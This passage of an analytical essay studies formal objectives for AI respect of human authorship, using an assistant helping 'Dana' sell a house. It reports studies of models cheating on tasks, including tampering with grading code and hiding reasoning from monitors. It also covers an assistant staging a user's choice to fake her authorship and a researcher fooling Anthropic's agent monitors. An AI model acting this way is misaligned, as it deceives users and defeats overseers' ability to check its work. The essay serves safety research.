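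The proof is simplest for an AI that can pick a policy at random and then stick to it. Suppose that obeying Dana is the best policy and ignoring her is the worst, both by authorship and by the formula. We can then rate any other policy by the chance of obeying, rather than ignoring her, that would be equally good. Say that showing her a hand-picked menu is as good as a 30% chance of obeying by authorship, but as good as a 70% chance by the formula. An AI that switches from a 50% chance of obeying to the menu then raises its score and reduces her authorship. To rule this out, every policy must have the same rating by both measures, which means that the formula ranks policies exactly as authorship does.

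The result is more hopeful if the AI has only a fixed list of policies, such as ten set ways of handling a sale. Skalse and colleagues prove that some useful formula then exists that differs from the true goal but isn't hackable. (The theorem fails in one unusual case, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects.) But the proof constructs the formula from the true goal, so a designer would have to write down authorship exactly to use this construction, and then wouldn't need a substitute for it.

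These theorems also assume that the true goal is a sum of points for what the AI does in each situation, and authorship doesn't seem to be such a sum. If Dana always says "sell", the same things happen in the order case and the backup case, so any such sum gives them the same score. A formula that distinguishes the two cases has to depend on what would have happened if she had said "keep", and the assistant needs a model of the world to work that out.

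Even if the formula is right, the AI's world model can be wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another under the model but lower in the real world. It proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the AI has a large range of policies to choose from. Even with a fixed list of policies, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable formula don't guarantee a safe model. The paper does guarantee a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead the AI can plan without exceeding a chosen amount of error. This might suit an assistant that answers one email at a time, but it wouldn't help much with a sale that affects the next twenty years of Dana's life.

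### Whether an AI would find the errors

A limited assistant might never reach the situations where a formula goes wrong. If it can only sort Dana's mail, it can't choose which buyers she meets. Skalse and colleagues also wrote in 2022 that hackability is "far from a guarantee" of hacking, and that developers had usually avoided hacking in practice.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for cheating by OpenAI's model o3 (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). It first checked suspiciously high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating. The second search found many more attempts, which the first had missed because a lot of them had failed. Checking only high scores therefore underestimates how often models try to cheat.

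Telling a model not to cheat doesn't reliably stop it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints METR's results for different instructions. The cheating rate was 80% with the original instructions, 80% when METR added a request not to cheat, 70% with a request not to "reward hack", and 95% when METR asked for only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

Later models still cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 leading models tasks with shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the grading code. According to Rogero, models explicitly justified the cheating in their reasoning in 72% of cheating episodes, and models that behaved well on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model in one analysis of cybersecurity tests sometimes tried to cheat.

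It isn't clear that more capable models cheat more often. AISI found no such trend, and Rogero reports mixed results from other studies, although the cheating has become more sophisticated. So a designer can't assume that the problem will grow or disappear as models improve.

Most of this evidence comes from programming and hacking tasks, where a computer calculates the score. Authorship is a vaguer quality, and the nearest comparison may be an accident at OpenAI that Rogero describes. To encourage a "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI trained a reward model, which scores a chatbot's replies during training. It happened to give higher scores to replies that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning them. A reward model for "respects the user's authorship" could similarly favour a phrase that usually appears when people make their own decisions.

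METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents with hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to finish them. But METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. That is reassuring about AIs plotting to run Dana's life, but an assistant could take the decision about the sale away from her without any such plot, just by finding the easiest way to complete a task called "let Dana decide".

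### Whether the errors pay

An assistant can exploit only some of the errors in a formula. It has no reason to seek out a situation where the formula gives Dana too little credit for something she did herself. Skalse and colleagues say the main weakness of their definition of hacking is that it also includes cases where a good result gets a low score. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing score wouldn't reward it for doing so.

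*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition of hacking. The designer picks a base policy, such as how a competent human secretary would handle Dana's affairs, and checks that the proxy and the true goal are correlated in the situations this policy produces. Hacking occurs only if optimizing the proxy gives a worse result than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses human feedback to correct a reward function and proves, under its assumptions, that the corrected version isn't hackable by this definition. But this guarantees only that Dana will be no worse off than with the secretary, and someone who can recognise authorship still has to supply the feedback.

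Errors in the other direction are already easy to find in the measures of authorship. Some count Dana's coin tosses as her contribution, some score a choice among 1,024 paint colours above the choice of whether to sell, and one penalizes damaging a goal but not destroying it. An assistant whose objective includes Dana's benefit is also likely to gain by exploiting these errors. When she wants something that is worse for her, the assistant has to give up some of that benefit to let her have it, but it can make her look like the author without giving up any.

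An AI can also earn reward by doing too little. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose training rewarded surface features of good answers and didn't penalize failing to reach a conclusion. The model's answers grew longer, used more citations and jargon, and never committed to a conclusion. Its score rose without any improvement in accuracy. An assistant rewarded for Dana's share of the work could similarly learn to do none of the work itself.

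### A weighted share

Consider an objective that adds a person's share to their benefit:

score = benefit + weight × human share

In the sales campaign that multiplies the quality of Dana's description by the number of buyers, full help from the assistant produces a benefit of 100 and gives her a share of 0.26. With no help, the benefit is 2 and her share is 1. Suppose the assistant can also give partial help, so that Dana does more of the work herself, with a benefit of 40 and a share of 0.5. Suppose it can also stage her choice by preparing the whole campaign and then asking her questions whose answers it has already arranged. The benefit is again 100, but her measured share is 1 because the record makes every decision look like hers.

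| Weight | Full help | Partial help | No help | Staged choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 113 | 65 | 52 | 150 |
| 100 | 126 | 90 | 102 | 200 |
| 200 | 152 | 140 | 202 | 300 |
| 300 | 178 | 190 | 302 | 400 |

Without the staged choice, full help and no help score the same when 100 + 0.26 × weight = 2 + weight, which gives a weight of 98/0.74, or about 132. Full help scores higher below that weight, so the assistant does almost everything, while no help scores higher above it and Dana gets a campaign worth 2.

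Partial help never has the highest weighted sum, although many people would probably choose it. It beats full help only if the weight is above 250, and no help only if the weight is below 76. An assistant could instead give full help about two-thirds of the time and no help the rest of the time. Dana's average share would still be 0.5, but the average benefit would be about 68 instead of 40. Whenever such a mixture is better than a compromise, one of the extremes has a higher weighted sum than the compromise.

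Once the staged choice is available, it scores highest at any positive weight. It beats no help by 98 regardless of the weight, and it beats full help by 0.74 × weight. A designer who doubled the weight because they cared more about authorship would therefore double what the AI gains by faking authorship instead of giving full help.

### Harms's combined objective

Harms's objective, which multiplied the increase in a person's power by a term for leaving their values alone, was much more careful than a weighted share. Even so, Harms warned from the start that the formula was certainly wrong in some ways and shouldn't be at the heart of any training process. It was part of a plan to build AIs whose only goal is corrigibility, meaning that they let people correct them and shut them down. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposed the same goal for foundation models,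 the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. The models' overriding objective would be to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them.

Later in 2025, Harms published an essay reporting that the objective rewards an AI for ruining the universe. In *0. CAST*, an overview of the original plan, he added a note that the formalism had "failed catastrophically".

The flaw comes from the subtraction in the definition of local power. Queen Alice's face shows a stranger's wishes, and we compare her dinner when she orders for herself with her dinner when she orders for the stranger. The full objective also averages over the values Alice might have. Suppose there are three foods, and everyone values their favourite at 1 and the other two at 0. Alice and the stranger are each equally likely to prefer any of the three. The servants can also spoil the dinner, which everyone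 values at −1.

Obedient servants bring whatever she orders. She gets 1 when she orders for herself. When she orders for the stranger, she gets 1/3 on average, because the stranger has the same favourite a third of the time. Her power is 1 − 1/3, or 2/3.

Other servants might compare her order with her face, spoiling the dinner if the two agree and bringing what she ordered if they don't. When she orders for the stranger, her order always agrees with her face, so she gets −1. When she orders for herself, the two agree only if she and the stranger share a favourite, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise she gets her favourite, so her average is 1/3. Her power is 1/3 − (−1) = 4/3, twice what obedient servants give her.

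But the stranger exists only in the calculation. Alice's real face shows her own wishes, which match her orders, so these servants would spoil her dinner every night. The formula doesn't penalize this, because if she and the stranger have the same values, the two situations it compares are identical and the spoiled dinners cancel out.

If the dinner is the whole world and the servants are a very powerful AI, the AI's best strategy is to obey people in situations that almost never occur and otherwise make everything as bad as possible by the widest range of values. It doesn't need to know what Alice wants if it can choose something that nearly everyone hates. Harms had assumed that this couldn't happen because the subtracted part depends only on the stranger's values, so the AI couldn't use it to hurt Alice in particular.

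The similarity term, the other half of the objective, doesn't prevent this. A spoiled dinner doesn't have to change what Alice likes, so the term can stay at 1. Even if her tastes did change, spoiling her dinners would still score higher than obeying her unless the similarity fell below 1/2, assuming she would have no power at all without servants.

Harms sketched two fixes. One drops the subtracted average. The other keeps it but, when calculating it, lets Alice's face show a third person's wishes, so that her order and her face no longer always match. A reviewer of the proposal suggested subtracting only half as much.

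| Formula | Obedient servants | Servants who spoil dinners |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| No subtraction | 1 | 0.33 |
| Third person's wishes on her face | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Subtract half | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Subtracting half only produces a tie here, and if everyone valued a spoiled dinner at −2, spoiling would win again by 1 to 0.83. Both of Harms's repairs favour obedience in this small example, but he recommends neither. Without the subtraction, an AI given an unclear order has a reason to do whatever would suit most possible values, which might include gathering power for itself until the order becomes clear. The version with a third person is more complicated, still has a minus sign, and in his view doesn't really capture what power is. He concludes that people should discard the formula except as a cautionary tale.

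The way this problem was found is at least as worrying as the mathematics. In 2024 Harms noticed a milder form, in which an AI makes the results of each order bad for people with other values, and wrote that it needed more thought. The researchers who read his work all seem to have missed the full version, which he found later while working through a toy problem at someone else's request. Few people were looking, and Wilbin, summarizing an interview with Harms, reports that effectively nobody works full-time on corrigibility.

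Harms now advises extreme caution about putting a minus sign in front of anything that represents a person's values. This doesn't rule out every measure that compares what happened with an alternative. Choice dependence subtracts the probability of a sale if Dana says "keep". An obedient assistant already gets the top score, because that probability can't fall below 0. The danger is greater when a formula subtracts how good the alternative would be for her, because an AI can then raise its score by making the alternative worse.

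### Optimizing less, or against more than one measure

One remedy is to use the measure as a constraint instead of a target. Suppose the assistant must maximize Dana's benefit while keeping her share at 0.5 or more. If staging is not available, it now chooses partial help, which no weight on the measure could make it do. But the staged choice also meets the constraint, and the assistant chooses it again because its benefit of 100 is higher. A constraint removes the need to choose a weight but does not correct the errors in the measure.

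Heitzig and Potham mention the option of requiring that human power never fall, but note that this may be impossible. Dana's power could fall because of an illness or a recession, whatever the assistant did. A strict requirement could also block a sale she had chosen, since selling lowers her power too.

Heitzig and Potham prefer soft maximization, in which the AI favours high-scoring actions but doesn't always pick the best, because full maximization could push any aspect of power that their measure misses to a bad extreme. In the weighted example with a weight of 100, suppose every 20 extra points make an option twice as likely. The assistant then stages Dana's choice 88% of the time. If it takes 100 extra points to make an option twice as likely, staging falls to 39%, but the assistant gives her no help 20% of the time.

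The result also depends on how many options there are. With ten slightly different ways to stage a choice, an AI on the gentler setting stages one 86% of the time. Soft maximization therefore works best when the bad options are rare and score only a little more than the good ones. Heitzig and Potham also suggest a penalty to discourage the AI from misleading people about how others will behave, and they call for independent experts to try to break the whole approach.

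An assistant could also use several measures at once. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an AI against a set of plausible proxies that all correlate well enough with the true goal, so that exploiting an error in just one of them no longer helps. For Dana's sale, we could take the lower of action dependence and value dependence. The mind reader then scores 0 because her words don't affect the outcome, and so does the rubber stamp, which ignores her wishes. The backup and switch cases already score 0 on both measures.

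Using both measures is a real improvement, since either one alone gives a full score to one of these cases. But the menu and persuasion cases still get a full score, because both measures take Dana's options and present wishes as given. Adding more measures helps only if they miss different cases. Judging the sale by her original wish would detect the persuasion, but it would also penalize an assistant that told her about the sinking foundations.

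### Audits and examples

Developers could instead keep a measure out of training and use it only to check the result. Training then doesn't directly reward the assistant for raising the score, so the measure's errors should stay closer to random. Rogero reports evidence for this separation: monitoring a model's written reasoning can help detect cheating, but when developers build the monitor into the training reward, models can learn to hide their reasoning and go on cheating.

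In the weighted example, the assistant can have a strong incentive to stage Dana's choice even when it risks a penalty. Suppose an auditor sometimes catches the staging and resets Dana's share to 0. With a weight of 100, staging still has the best expected score as long as the chance of getting caught is below 74%. An assistant that learns from these penalties also scores higher if it gets better at avoiding the auditor.

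Keeping a measure out of the reward is harder than it sounds, because developers respond to audits. Suppose a bad assistant has a 10% chance of passing an audit by luck, and a company keeps trying versions until one passes. After 20 versions, the chance that at least one bad assistant has passed is 88%, even though nobody trained on the score. Harms makes a similar point about engine repair. If a mechanic keeps changing parts until a grinding noise stops, the fault may still be there.

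An audit can also miss an assistant that deceives it. A METR researcher spent several weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Playing the part of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, though the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. An audit by itself also gives the assistant no reason to respect Dana's authorship, so that reason has to come from some other part of its training.

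Even before he found the flaw, Harms preferred to train an AI on carefully chosen examples instead of a formula. He trusts people to notice subtle misbehaviour in a concrete situation more than he trusts anyone to write the right equation. The examples could include the burglary campaign as manipulation and the surveyor's report as advice, without anyone having to explain the difference in symbols. Training on examples also prevents the kind of disaster that a single minus sign caused.

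Wei Dai worried that the examples would mix different ideas about what counts as manipulation, so whether the AI learned a sensible one would be a matter of luck. Harms largely accepted this. He would start with uncontroversial examples from a small set of familiar tasks, train the AI to be passive everywhere else, and gradually relax that restriction. That seems prudent, but a passive assistant isn't much use to someone who wants to sell a house, and uncontroversial examples leave out the hard cases.

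How developers use the examples also matters. If they train a reward model on them and then optimize an assistant against it, they are still rewarding a formula, though a learned one. Skalse and colleagues think such learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them only to train a system in a controlled setting and then checking the system before release.

An AI that copies the examples directly doesn't search for high scores, but it can still learn the wrong rule. Rogero describes models trained to detect pneumonia from labelled X-rays. They learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Similarly, if Dana had typed "sell" in every good example, an assistant might learn that a sale is hers whenever she types the word.
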